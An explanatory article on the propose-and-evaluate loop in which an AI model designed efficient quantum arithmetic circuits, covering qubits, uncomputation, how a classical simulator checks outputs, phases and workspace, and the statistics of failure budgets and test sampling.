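# The automated propose-and-evaluate loop behind Claude's October 2026 quantum circuit designs

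## What was done, and the quantum computing needed to follow it

A quantum circuit is a list of operations that a quantum computer carries out in order. In October 2026, four researchers published circuits that Claude Mythos 5, an AI model from Anthropic, had designed in an automated loop. The model wrote a circuit as code, a separate program tested and scored it, and the model used the result in its next attempt.

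Andi Gu of Harvard's physics department led the work through Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, mentored by Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic. Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin of Harvard collaborated; Lukin is also affiliated with QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers. Their paper came out on 15 October, and Anthropic published a post for general readers, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), the next day. 林 (2026) reported for Taiwanese readers, in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, that the team also released its task descriptions, circuits and testing programs in a public repository named uncompute. Anyone who knows some Python can rerun the tests on an ordinary computer, though repeating the whole search would take a lot of model time.

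Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, set eight tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. In seven of them, the new circuits need fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive operation, explained below) than the best earlier designs. The eighth task was modular inversion, which is taking a reciprocal in clock arithmetic. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. For this task, the search found a new architecture that makes a previously impractical classical algorithm, divsteps, usable on a quantum computer, with a much better trade-off between qubits and Toffoli gates. The team calculated the qubit and gate counts from the circuit descriptions and ran nothing on quantum hardware.

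### Qubits, gates and circuits

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit also has two states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, but it can be in a superposition, a weighted combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and ends the superposition. Engineers build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light.

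Several qubits together have one amplitude for each string of bits they could hold. Each string is called a basis state. Three qubits have eight basis states, from |000⟩ to |111⟩, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Amplitudes can be negative, so when a computation reaches the same basis state by two routes, the two contributions can cancel. This is called interference. Quantum algorithms depend on it, and a good one makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. A circuit therefore has to get the signs right as well as the bits. The plus or minus sign it attaches to a basis state is called the phase. A wrong phase doesn't affect the result if the qubits are measured straight away, but it spoils any later interference.

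A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits. The X gate flips a qubit, and the CNOT gate flips one qubit if another is 1. The Toffoli gate flips a target qubit if two others are both 1. If the target starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. AND and NOT (the X gate) are enough to build any arithmetic an ordinary computer does. A circuit is a fixed sequence of gates, similar to a very long program listing.

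Real qubits are noisy. Error correction spreads one dependable *logical* qubit over a group of unreliable *physical* ones, so that the machine can catch and repair errors as they occur. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, and the bank JPMorganChase recently ran an algorithm on 12 logical qubits using 97 physical ones, or about eight physical qubits per logical qubit. The run used 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, and the experimenters did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation. A circuit with millions of gates needs far lower error rates, which usually means many more physical qubits for each logical one.

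Every qubit count in the October results is a count of logical qubits. Existing machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits, according to Anthropic. Because of this difference, a machine with 1,000 physical qubits could not run the new circuit that occupies 935 logical qubits at its peak.

### Why arithmetic is awkward on a quantum computer

Most of the work in many quantum algorithms is ordinary calculation, such as adding, multiplying, looking up a table, or decoding an error-correcting code. But the input is a superposition of many numbers, and the circuit has to work for all of them at once. Gu and colleagues single out two resulting constraints that ordinary programmers don't face.

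A quantum circuit cannot branch on an intermediate value. Euclid's method, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing repeatedly until the remainder is zero. A normal program checks the remainder after each step and stops when it reaches zero, perhaps after five steps for one pair of numbers and a hundred for another. On a quantum computer, checking the remainder is a measurement, which would destroy the superposition. The designer therefore has to fix the whole sequence of gates in advance and use a qubit to control each data-dependent step, so that the step acts on only some of the superposed inputs. An if/else needs the gates for both arms, and a loop has to run for as many steps as the slowest input needs. If the task tolerates a small failure rate, though, the designer can leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs would use.

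The other constraint is that every quantum operation except measurement must be reversible, meaning that another operation could undo it. So no two inputs may give the same output. Plain AND breaks this rule, since an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by keeping both inputs and writing the answer on a third qubit. Overwriting a variable, as conventional programs constantly do, also breaks the rule, because "set x to 0" gives the same result whatever x was before. A naive translation of such a program keeps every old value, so it needs more and more qubits.

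The designer also can't leave old values in the workspace qubits at the end, because they can disrupt interference. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it to a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 always gives |0⟩, because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel. Now suppose an earlier step left a copy of the qubit's value in a workspace qubit, so that the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The two qubits are entangled, meaning that neither has a definite state of its own. If the same gate is applied to the first qubit, measuring that qubit gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The contributions to 1 no longer cancel, because the workspace qubit is 0 in one and 1 in the other. This happens even if nobody measures the workspace qubit.

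A circuit has to clear its temporary values, but it can't erase them, so it reverses the computation that produced them. This is called uncomputation. 林 compares it to a sum done on paper, where the answer stays and the scratch work must be removed, but only by the approved procedure. For example, a circuit can find the AND of four bits a, b, c and d with three Toffoli gates. The first writes a AND b on a workspace qubit, the second writes c AND d on another, and the third writes the AND of those two results on an answer qubit. Repeating the first two gates then returns both workspace qubits to zero. In total, the circuit uses seven qubits and five Toffoli gates, two of which only clear the workspace.

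In larger circuits, the designer has to decide when to do the tidying. If the circuit needs a value at step 10 and again at step 1,000, the designer can keep it in its qubits throughout, or clear it after step 10 and recompute it later, which frees the qubits in between but takes more gates.

A measurement can clear some values with fewer Toffoli gates. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, a separate paper from Google Quantum AI dated 22 October. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the workspace qubit held, so it reveals nothing about the input and the superposition survives. However, the measurement can introduce a phase error. If the outcome is 1, every basis state in which the workspace qubit held 1 picks up a minus sign, which the circuit must then remove. The circuit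 can branch on the outcome because it is an ordinary bit. For the AND of two qubits, the correction is a single low-overhead gate that flips the sign when both are 1. In the four-bit example, this reduces the Toffoli count from five to three. The method helps only when the sign is easy to correct, which may not be the case for a complicated function.

### Why Toffoli gates and qubits are the scarce resources

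Under error correction, some gates take more resources than others. Most schemes need relatively few resources for the Clifford gates, which include X, CNOT and Hadamard. General computation also requires a non-Clifford gate, usually the T gate. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) notes that the T gate takes substantially more resources in many architectures. The machine typically has to prepare and purify a special quantum state for every T gate it performs. A Toffoli gate can't be built from Clifford gates alone, so each one uses T gates, and Toffoli gates account for nearly all the T gates in an arithmetic circuit.

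In 2018, *Halving the cost of quantum addition* showed that a better construction could reduce the number of T gates needed to add two n-bit numbers from about 8n to about 4n. It used a temporary AND that takes four T gates to make and none to erase. For 256-bit numbers, this reduces the count from roughly 2,000 T gates to 1,000 for each addition, and a large calculation repeats the addition many thousands of times.

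Both counts matter in practice because an algorithm that needs fewer qubits can run on a more modest machine, and one with fewer gates will usually finish sooner (Antipov, 2026, *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*). Gu and colleagues score a design by multiplying its Toffoli gates by its peak qubits, so halving the gates while doubling the qubits leaves the score unchanged. Lower scores are better. The four-bit AND scores 5 × 7 = 35 in its first version and 3 × 7 = 21 in its second.

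The product is a rough measure of the resources a circuit needs. It leaves out how the machine schedules its operations and which qubits it can connect, and, as 林 reports, the paper acknowledges that the right score depends on the hardware and the application. Someone with a small, fast machine would accept more gates in exchange for fewer qubits. Leaner circuits lower the requirements for the hardware, but, as Antipov points out, they do nothing about the noise, the error correction or the control electronics.

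### The loop, and why a classical computer can do the checking

The search starts from a specification, a plain-language description of what the circuit must compute. Claude proposes a candidate, a Python program that generates the circuit's gates. The evaluator, a program separate from the model, tests the candidate's answers, phases and workspace, and counts its gates and qubits. Claude receives the errors and the score, then writes the next candidate. Each cycle is called a round. The search follows several lines of design at the same time and keeps the candidates that look useful.

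The propose-and-evaluate loop would not work for quantum circuits in general, because the evaluator could not simulate large ones. To simulate an arbitrary circuit on n qubits, a classical computer has to track all 2ⁿ amplitudes. At 40 qubits that is about 1.1 trillion numbers, or some 17 terabytes at ordinary precision, and each additional qubit doubles it. Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 40 qubits. Automated circuit optimizers have mostly avoided the need for testing by applying rewriting rules that are known to preserve what a circuit does. But this limits them to variations on the circuit they started with, and a rewriting rule will not replace one algorithm with another.

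Arithmetic circuits avoid this problem because an X, CNOT or Toffoli gate takes a single basis state to another single basis state, never to a superposition. Gates that only change phases leave the bits unchanged, and the coin-toss measurement just described also leaves a single basis state. So if the input is one definite string of bits, the simulator needs to store only one bit per qubit and a phase. For the 935-qubit circuit, that is 935 bits and a sign instead of 2⁹³⁵ amplitudes. The running time is proportional to the number of gates. Khattar and colleagues' own simulator checked 102,400 inputs to a decoding circuit in 150 seconds on one processor core.

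On a real quantum computer, the circuit would receive a superposition of many inputs, but the evaluator tests those inputs one at a time. This is valid because quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the output for a superposition is the same weighted combination of the outputs for its parts. A circuit is therefore correct for every superposition if, for every basis state, it gives the right bits and the right phase and returns its workspace to zero. The test has to include the phase because a circuit could give the right bits for every input and still have phase errors that disrupt the interference.

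The argument requires *every* basis state. The evaluator can test them all when the input is small, but a 256-bit input has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so it can test only a random sample.

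## How a task is specified and a candidate is checked

Before a search can start, someone has to write down what a correct circuit does, precisely enough for a program to check whether a candidate does it. 林 reports that the public repository contains reference functions as well as the plain-language specifications. A reader can look up a task's inputs, expected answer, required precision and failure conditions there.

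### A task from the repository

Modular inversion makes a good example because its rules are short. The repository tests it as part of adding two points on an elliptic curve, which requires an inverse. Some modern cryptography relies on a problem about such points that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. The quantum algorithm that could solve it performs this addition repeatedly.

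An elliptic curve here is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7 in arithmetic modulo a prime p. Adding two points on the curve, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), gives a third point (x₃, y₃):

λ = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂

y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁

To add the points (1, 5) and (3, 0) with p = 17, we first find the slope, λ = −5/2. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by its inverse, which is 9 because 2 × 9 = 18, or 1 modulo 17. So λ = −45, which is 6 modulo 17. Then x₃ = 36 − 1 − 3 = 32, or 15 modulo 17, and y₃ = 6 × (1 − 15) − 5 = −89, or 13 modulo 17. The sum is (15, 13). In a quantum circuit, finding the inverse takes most of the resources, according to Antipov. The rest is a few additions, subtractions and multiplications.

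A reference function for this task is the three formulas written as ordinary code. Python has a built-in modular inverse, so they take about three lines. The code can overwrite variables, branch on its data and stop early, because it runs only on a classical computer with one definite input. A researcher can therefore write the test for a circuit without knowing how to build a good one.

The specification also has to state which qubits hold which values at the start and end. The test uses a 256-bit prime, so the two coordinates of one point take 512 qubits. Only one of the two points is in superposition. The other is a known constant, as is usual in this algorithm, so it needs no qubits. Storing both points would take 1,024 qubits, more than the circuit's 935.

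A paper from Singapore Management University sets out such a specification in full. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, followed Gu and colleagues' method with an evaluator of their own. Their circuits calculate what a financial contract pays out along a simulated path of market movements. One line states the required action:

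|z⟩|θ⟩|0⟩ → |z⟩|θ + A(z) mod 2²²⟩|0⟩

Here z is the market path, which takes 300 qubits for one of the two contracts. The 22-bit register θ can start with any value, A(z) is the payoff expressed as an angle, and the last register is the workspace. A correct circuit leaves z unchanged, adds A(z) to θ and returns the workspace to zero, for every starting value of θ and every outcome of any measurements inside the circuit. The circuit adds to θ instead of overwriting it because addition is reversible, so a later step can subtract the same number.

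### Precision and the failure budget

Point addition has an exact answer, so every bit of a correct result must match the reference function. Some functions need a tolerance instead. The payoff angle, for example, is the arcsine of a square root, which generally can't be represented exactly in a finite number of bits. Sharma and Lau allow an error of 10⁻⁵ radians. Their register stores the angle in units of 2⁻²⁰ radians, just under a millionth of a radian, so the circuit's integer can be off by about ten units and still pass. A looser tolerance makes a task easier because the designer can use shorter registers and smaller tables.

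The failure budget is a separate allowance for inputs on which the circuit gives the wrong answer. For point addition, 林 reports that the grading program tests a circuit on 100,000 sampled inputs and passes it if it fails on at most 20 (0.02%). A designer can use this allowance to shorten the circuit. The new circuits find the inverse with divsteps, which repeats one simple step a number of times that depends on the input. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, shows that 590 repeats are always enough. The circuit does 533, about 10% fewer, and the rare inputs that need more count against the failure budget.

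Rare failures are acceptable when the surrounding algorithm can still work despite them. Someone using a quantum computer to find a secret key can test the key on an ordinary computer and rerun the algorithm if the key is wrong. Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), an optimization algorithm, is even more tolerant. Khattar and colleagues, who worked on a decoder inside DQI, note that DQI doesn't require the decoder to succeed on every input.

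A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs, so the specification has to define how to draw the samples. Sharma and Lau draw market paths with the probabilities from their pricing model. A circuit that fails only when all the prices crash on the first day can easily pass, because the sampler will almost never draw such a path. Their budget is stricter than the one for point addition. It allows one angle outside the tolerance in 100,000 paths, but a single altered input, leftover workspace value or wrong sign is enough to reject the candidate.

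### From Python to a list of gates

A candidate is a Python program. The evaluator runs the program to produce a fixed list of gates, which Sharma and Lau call a gate tape, and then tests that list rather than the Python code.

The Python program can still use loops and if/else that depend only on constants. For example, to add 13 to a register, it can go through the binary digits of 13 (1101) and emit certain gates only where the digit is 1. It can also calculate tables of constants, or search for the shortest way to build a multiplication. All of this happens before there is any input, so the resulting list of gates is the same for every input, as a quantum computer requires. Since a candidate's output is only this list, it can't break the rule against branching on intermediate values.

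Scoring from the list also keeps the candidate from supplying its own resource counts. In Sharma and Lau's setup, the scorer runs as a separate process, checks that the list is valid and recounts the resources from scratch. All their published figures come from that recount.

The list may contain only gates that the evaluator can simulate by tracking one set of bits and a sign. These include the X, CNOT and Toffoli gates and the controlled swap, which exchanges two qubits if a third is 1. The Z, CZ and CCZ gates also qualify because they change only the sign. They act on one, two and three qubits respectively, and flip the sign if all of those qubits are 1.

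The Hadamard gate doesn't qualify, because it turns one basis state into a superposition of two. After thirty Hadamard gates on different qubits, the simulator would have to track about a billion basis states. A Hadamard gate is allowed immediately before a measurement of the same qubit, a combination that circuits use to erase workspace values. The measurement brings the two basis states back to one, so a simulator can treat the pair as a single operation. Sharma and Lau call a circuit *kickmix* if a classical computer can check its bits, signs and measurement-based cleanup in this way.

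These rules exclude some known designs. One method of addition, for example, applies a quantum Fourier transform to a number, rotates the phases and transforms back. It needs very little workspace, but between the two transforms the register is in a superposition of many values, even if the input was a single value. An evaluator that tracks one string of bits can't test this method, so a search that depends on such an evaluator can't find it or anything similar.

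### Following one input through the circuit

For each test, the simulator writes the input into an array with one bit per qubit, sets the sign to plus and works through the list of gates. For a Toffoli gate, it flips one bit if two others are both 1. For a CZ gate, it flips the sign if two bits are both 1. No gate involves more than three bits and the sign, however many qubits the circuit has.

One of the published point-addition circuits has 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, so testing it on 100,000 inputs takes about 400 billion Toffoli operations. But an ordinary processor handles 64 bits in a single instruction, so a simulator can test 64 inputs at once by packing them side by side in machine words. That reduces the count to about 6 billion Toffoli operations, and a well-written program can finish the whole test in minutes. Faster tests speed up the search, because the model can't use a result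 until the test finishes.

People checked circuits this way long before language models designed them. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) reports simulations of complete point-addition circuits for primes of up to 521 bits, about twice the length in the new task. More recently, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* gives ease of testing as one reason to build its arithmetic from Toffoli and CNOT gates.

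When the simulator reaches the end of the list, it checks that the output bits match the reference function's answer, that every workspace qubit is back at zero, and that the sign is plus for every input. A minus sign on every input would also be harmless, because only sign differences between basis states affect interference, but requiring plus is a simple way to rule out those differences. If the specification says that the circuit must preserve its input, the evaluator checks that too.

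A circuit can pass any two of the three checks and fail the third. In *Quantum Oracle Engineering*, a course for programmers, Shukla warns that a clean workspace doesn't guarantee a right answer. People used to ordinary programming more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a right answer guarantees a clean workspace, because an ordinary function is finished once it returns the right value.

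### Counting gates and qubits

A candidate that passes gets a score, which is its number of Toffoli gates multiplied by its peak qubits. Sharma and Lau's scorer counts Toffoli, CCZ and controlled-swap gates, each of which takes one Toffoli gate and some low-overhead gates to build. X, CNOT and CZ gates and measurements add nothing to the score. The peak is the largest number of qubits in use at any moment, including the input and output as well as the workspace. A workspace qubit counts only once if the circuit returns it to zero before reusing it. For example, if a circuit has 300 input and output qubits and two stages that each need 100 workspace qubits, its peak is 400 when the second stage reuses the first stage's workspace.

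If a machine carries out Toffoli gates one after another at a steady rate, the number of gates determines how long the computation takes. Multiplying that number by the number of qubits combines how much of the machine the circuit occupies and for how long into one figure, much as a builder might estimate a job in worker-days.

Because the score is the product of the two counts, cutting the qubits by 1% improves it as much as cutting the Toffoli gates by 1%. The point-addition circuit with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits has a score of about 3.75 billion, and saving one more qubit would improve that score if it added fewer than 4,290 Toffoli gates. So if a value occupies a qubit when the circuit is using the most qubits, and recomputing it takes 2,000 Toffoli gates, the model should clear the value and recompute it later.

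A circuit's score depends heavily on the stage that uses the most qubits. A circuit with 1,000 Toffoli gates that needs 50 qubits for most of its length and 100 in one short stage scores 1,000 × 100 = 100,000, the same as if it needed 100 qubits throughout. If adding 200 Toffoli gates brings the peak down to 60 qubits, the score falls to 1,200 × 60 = 72,000. Much of the work of lowering a score is therefore finding and rearranging the stage that sets the peak.

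The qubit count also has a lower limit. In Sharma and Lau's first contract, the market path and the angle take up 322 qubits, and their best-scoring circuit peaks at 442. Even removing the other 120 without adding any gates would lower the score by only 27%. Any larger improvement would have to come from the Toffoli count, which has no such obvious limit.

### What the score leaves out

The score suits some machines better than others. The timing argument above assumes that Toffoli gates run one at a time. On a machine that can run ten at once, a circuit whose gates are independent will finish much sooner than one with the same score in which every gate waits for the one before. Sharma and Lau say that their counts are not estimates of running time or of physical qubits.

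Other groups have chosen differently for closely related problems. In the 2017 resource estimates, reducing qubits came first and reducing Toffoli gates second. Khattar and colleagues score their decoder by Q²T, where Q is the number of qubits and T the number of Toffoli gates, so a 1% cut in qubits is worth as much as a 2% cut in Toffoli gates.

The choice of score can change which circuit ranks first. For their second financial contract, Sharma and Lau built one circuit with 8,381 Toffoli gates and 269 qubits, and another with 7,921 Toffoli gates and 277 qubits. The second is 2.7% better by the simple product, but the first is 0.2% better by Q²T and is also better if qubits are compared before gates. Differences this small hardly matter in practice, but a search uses its score to make thousands of small choices, so a different score could lead it to a very different design. The same tradeoff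 appears in the repository's point-addition task, which lists several circuits, some with fewer gates and some with fewer qubits, and no single baseline to beat.

The "number of Toffoli gates" can mean the number in the circuit or the number that run in a given execution. These can differ because a circuit may include gates that run only if an earlier measurement gave 1. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open challenge to improve point-addition circuits. The challenge also ranks entries by qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates, but it uses the average number of Toffoli gates executed in its tests. *ECDSA.Fail* warns that this average is neither a count of the gates in the circuit nor a measure of the hardware resources needed. The challenge's starting circuit used 2,715 qubits and an average of 3,960,753 Toffoli gates. That average may not be comparable with the 4,006,673 Toffoli gates in the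 935-qubit circuit, because the two numbers may measure different things.

With a fixed failure budget, failures within the budget don't affect the score. A point-addition circuit that fails on 20 of the 100,000 inputs gets the same score as one that never fails, while one that fails on 21 is rejected. A search that minimizes the score will therefore tend to use up the budget, since it can remove parts of the circuit without penalty until it reaches the limit. Sharma and Lau's best-scoring circuit for the first contract achieved its score partly by shortening registers wherever an overflow was unlikely. It has 5,075 Toffoli gates, against 6,888 in a sturdier version, but it makes more mistakes when prices are close to one of the contract's thresholds.

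Khattar and colleagues instead calculate how many times a user would have to run the circuit. If each run succeeds with probability p, reducing the overall chance of failure to δ takes ln δ / ln(1 − p) runs. For δ = 1%, a circuit that succeeds 90% of the time needs two runs, and one that succeeds 50% of the time needs between six and seven. Under this rule, halving the resources used per run would be a mistake if it lowered the success rate from 90% to 50%. This rule seems better for an algorithm that people will rerun anyway. A fixed budget makes more sense for an operation like point addition, which is one step of a long computation and has to work nearly every time.

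### A toy task on five qubits

A very small task illustrates all three checks. The specification is to flip the qubit t if a, b and c are all 1, and to leave a, b and c unchanged. The reference function is one line of code that sets t to t XOR (a AND b AND c). The answer must be exact, and the failure budget is zero. The starting program is an empty Python function for the model to fill in.

The circuit needs a fifth qubit, s, as workspace. On four qubits, every X, CNOT or Toffoli gate swaps an even number of pairs among the 16 basis states, so any sequence of these gates produces an even permutation. The task requires swapping only |1110⟩ and |1111⟩, which is an odd permutation.

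The obvious circuit has three Toffoli gates. The first writes a AND b to s. The second flips t if s and c are both 1. The third repeats the first, which returns s to 0. In simulation, with the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, t = 0, s becomes 1, then t becomes 1, then s returns to 0. The evaluator can try all 16 possible inputs. The circuit passes, with a score of 3 × 5 = 15.

If the model left out the last gate to save a Toffoli, the score would be 2 × 5 = 10, and t would still be right for all 16 inputs. But s would stay at 1 for the four inputs where a and b are both 1, so the workspace check would reject the circuit. The leftover value matters because s would remain entangled with a and b, whereas in an ordinary program it would look harmless.

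A circuit can legitimately get to 10 by measuring s to erase it. After the second Toffoli gate, the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to s and then measures it. If the outcome is 0, no correction is needed. If the outcome is 1, every basis state in which s used to be 1 has picked up a minus sign, because the Hadamard gate turns |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. These are exactly the basis states in which a and b are both 1, so a CZ gate on a and b flips their signs back. An X gate then resets s from 1 to 0. The CZ and X gates don't add to the Toffoli count, so the circuit passes all three checks with two Toffoli gates and five qubits.

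The simulator can handle this without a superposition. It picks the outcome at random, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the outcome and s are both 1, it flips the sign. It then sets s to 0 and, if the outcome was 1, applies the CZ correction.

If the model leaves out the correction, the output is still right, and s is always zero because a measured qubit is easy to reset whatever it held before. The workspace check therefore can't detect the mistake. Only the sign is wrong, and only when a, b and the random measurement result are all 1.

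An uncorrected sign can still change a later result. Let b be 1 and c be 0, and let a be in the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The task should leave a unchanged, so a Hadamard gate on a should then give 0 with certainty. If the measurement of s gave 1 and nothing corrected the sign, a is in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and the same Hadamard gate gives 1 with certainty.

| Version of the circuit | Toffoli gates | Score | Output | Workspace | Phase |
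|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear s with a third Toffoli gate | 3 | 15 | pass | pass | pass |
| Leave s as it is | 2 | 10 | pass | fail | pass |
| Measure s and correct the sign | 2 | 10 | pass | pass | pass |
| Measure s without correcting the sign | 2 | 10 | pass | pass | fail |

The saving depends on what s holds. If a circuit erased a qubit holding a AND b AND c by measurement, the correction would be a CCZ gate on a, b and c, which counts as a Toffoli gate. It would run half the time, so it would add 1 to the circuit's gate count but 0.5 to the average that *ECDSA.Fail* uses.

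The last row of the table also shows that trying every input isn't always enough. Four of the 16 inputs have a and b both equal to 1. If an evaluator ran each input once, the measurement outcome for each of these four would be random, and with probability 1/16 all four would be 0 and the faulty circuit would pass. For the toy task, the evaluator can run every input with both outcomes. A circuit with a thousand such measurements has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, so the evaluator has to sample outcomes as well as inputs. With 100,000 random tests, the missing correction in the toy circuit would show up about 12,500 times. But if the workspace qubit were 1 for only one input in 100,000, the same mistake would show up about once in 200,000 tests, and the circuit would probably pass.

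## What passing the evaluator does and does not establish

The point-addition test runs a circuit on 100,000 random inputs and allows 20 failures. Because a random sample can only estimate the failure rate over all possible inputs, a circuit can pass even if that rate is above 0.02%.

### What 20 failures in 100,000 means

Suppose a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs. In N random tests it will fail μ = Nε times on average, but the number varies from one set of tests to the next. When failures are rare, the probability of exactly k failures is very close to

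P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. Adding this up for k = 0 to 20 gives the probability that the circuit passes.

| True failure rate | Average failures in 100,000 tests | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.015% | 15 | 92% |
| 0.020% | 20 | 56% |
| 0.025% | 25 | 19% |
| 0.030% | 30 | 3.5% |
| 0.040% | 40 | 0.04% |

The test almost always accepts a circuit that fails at half the allowed rate and almost always rejects one that fails at twice the allowed rate. Between those rates, the result depends a lot on chance.

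The number of failures is more informative than the verdict. A circuit that failed exactly 20 times and one that never failed both pass, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 0.029% for the first and is below 0.003% for the second. The public results file marks circuits "OK", and 林 points out that this is the verdict of the authors' own evaluation tool under each task's rules.

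A search tends to use up its failure budget, so the final circuit may well have a failure rate close to the limit, where the test is least reliable.

Two easy changes would make the test more reliable. One is to lower the limit. If the rule allowed 12 failures instead of 20, a circuit with a true rate of exactly 0.02% would pass only 4% of the time. The other is to use more inputs. With a million inputs and a limit of 200 failures, a circuit with a true rate of 0.03% would have less than one chance in a billion of passing. This takes ten times as long, which would slow down a search but is practical for one final check.

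Claude used a much larger sample to design another circuit, the decoder for the optimization algorithm DQI. According to Antipov, Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that the decoder almost never has to store more than one exceptional intermediate value. The circuit therefore sets aside 19 qubits for such values instead of the hundreds that the worst case would need. About one run in 10,000 needs more space and fails, which the task permits. At that rate, 403 million simulations would include about 40,000 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 1%. A test on 100,000 inputs would include about 10 failures, and could easily include 5 or 15. The simulations measure only how often this shortcut fails, so the evaluator still has to catch errors elsewhere in the decoder, such as a misplaced gate.

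### Many attempts at one test

A search tests many candidates, which makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass by chance. A circuit that fails on 0.03% of inputs has a 3.5% chance of passing one test, but about a 50% chance (1 − 0.965²⁰) of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. A circuit that fails on 0.04% of inputs would pass at least once in 1,000 attempts about 30% of the time.

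The attempts are independent if the evaluator draws new inputs each time. If it reuses the same 100,000 inputs, resubmitting an identical circuit gives an identical result, but the model can adjust its candidates until they do well on those particular inputs. For example, ten shortcuts might save the same number of gates and fail equally often overall. On any one sample, some of them will cause fewer failures by chance, and if the search picks those, the measured failure rate will be lower than the true rate.

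The usual remedy is to finish the design, then test it once on inputs that the search did not use. A circuit with a true rate of 0.03% that passed the first test by luck would have only a 3.5% chance of passing again. This works only if the retest is final. If the search resumes after each failed retest, the retest becomes part of the search, and after 20 such candidates the probability that one has passed by luck is back to about one half. Because the team published its circuits, anyone can now run this kind of retest on their own inputs.

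In the open point-addition challenge that *ECDSA.Fail* describes, participants could deliberately search for lucky tests. The evaluator ran each circuit on 9,024 test points and rejected it if it failed on any of them. To avoid a fixed public test set, the evaluator generated the points from a hash of the submitted list of gates. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the list changes at all, so nobody could know the test points before finishing the circuit.

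However, a submitter could change the fingerprint without changing what the circuit does, because two X gates in a row on the same qubit cancel out. Each submission ended with 48 such pairs, and each pair could go on either of two qubits. That gives 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, versions of the same circuit, all with the same score and true failure rate, but each with its own test points. A submitter could try versions until one had no failures on its test points.

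A version with true failure rate ε passes with probability (1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴. This is 41% for a failure rate of 0.01%, about 1 in 8,300 for 0.1%, and about 1 in 70 million for 0.2%. Trying a version takes little work because the submitter can abandon it at the first failure, which at a rate of 0.2% comes after about 500 inputs on average. With 2⁴⁸ versions available, at least one would probably pass for any failure rate up to about 0.37%. Hiding a failure rate of 1% would take more than 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

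The organizers knew about this weakness and retested a series of submissions on 50,000 common inputs. The success rates were close to 100%, so dividing each score by its success rate hardly changed the record of progress. They also adapted their best circuit for a more efficient version of the full algorithm and tested the result on 100,000 random inputs. It failed on 191 of them, nearly ten times the 20 allowed for Claude's circuits. A rule of no failures in 9,024 tests is no stricter than 20 in 100,000 if the submitter can choose among trillions of test sets. A fair comparison of scores from the two projects therefore needs to include failure rates.

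### Inputs that a random sample misses

A failure rate is an average over inputs, so a circuit with a very low rate can still fail every time on certain inputs. Participants in the challenge saved gates partly by shortening carries. For example, a circuit that adds 1 to a 256-bit number but carries no further than 20 places is wrong whenever the last 20 bits are all 1, which happens for about one random number in a million. There is a 9% chance that such a number appears in 100,000 tests, and the resulting error would count as one of the 20 permitted failures. But the circuit always gives the wrong answer for 1,048,575, which is twenty 1s in binary.

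A circuit's failures on a millionth of the inputs are harmless if the surrounding algorithm spreads its superposition evenly over all the inputs, because the bad inputs then make up only a millionth of the superposition. The failures become a problem if the algorithm uses certain inputs much more often than the random sample does.

The standard formula for point addition fails on a few inputs. It divides by x₂ − x₁ to find the slope, so it doesn't work when the two points have the same x-coordinate, which happens when they are identical or mirror images of each other. It also can't handle the point at infinity O, the zero of elliptic-curve arithmetic, because O has no coordinates. The challenge excluded these cases from its tests, and its organizers do not claim that the circuits handle them. For random points on a 256-bit curve, the probability of drawing such a case is about 1 in 10⁷⁷,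 so excluding them makes no difference to the measured failure rate.

The full algorithm starts its running total at O, so even a circuit that passed every random test would receive an unsupported input at the first addition. *ECDSA.Fail* describes how to avoid this by writing the first point directly into the register instead of adding it to O. This also saves one addition.

The other input can also be O. In the more efficient version of the algorithm, each addition takes its second point from a table of 65,536 multiples of a fixed point, and the first entry is zero times that point, which is O. So about 0.0015% of the superposition selects O at each addition. This is well under the 0.02% allowance but far more than 1 in 10⁷⁷, and the designer has to either handle the case separately or count it as a failure.

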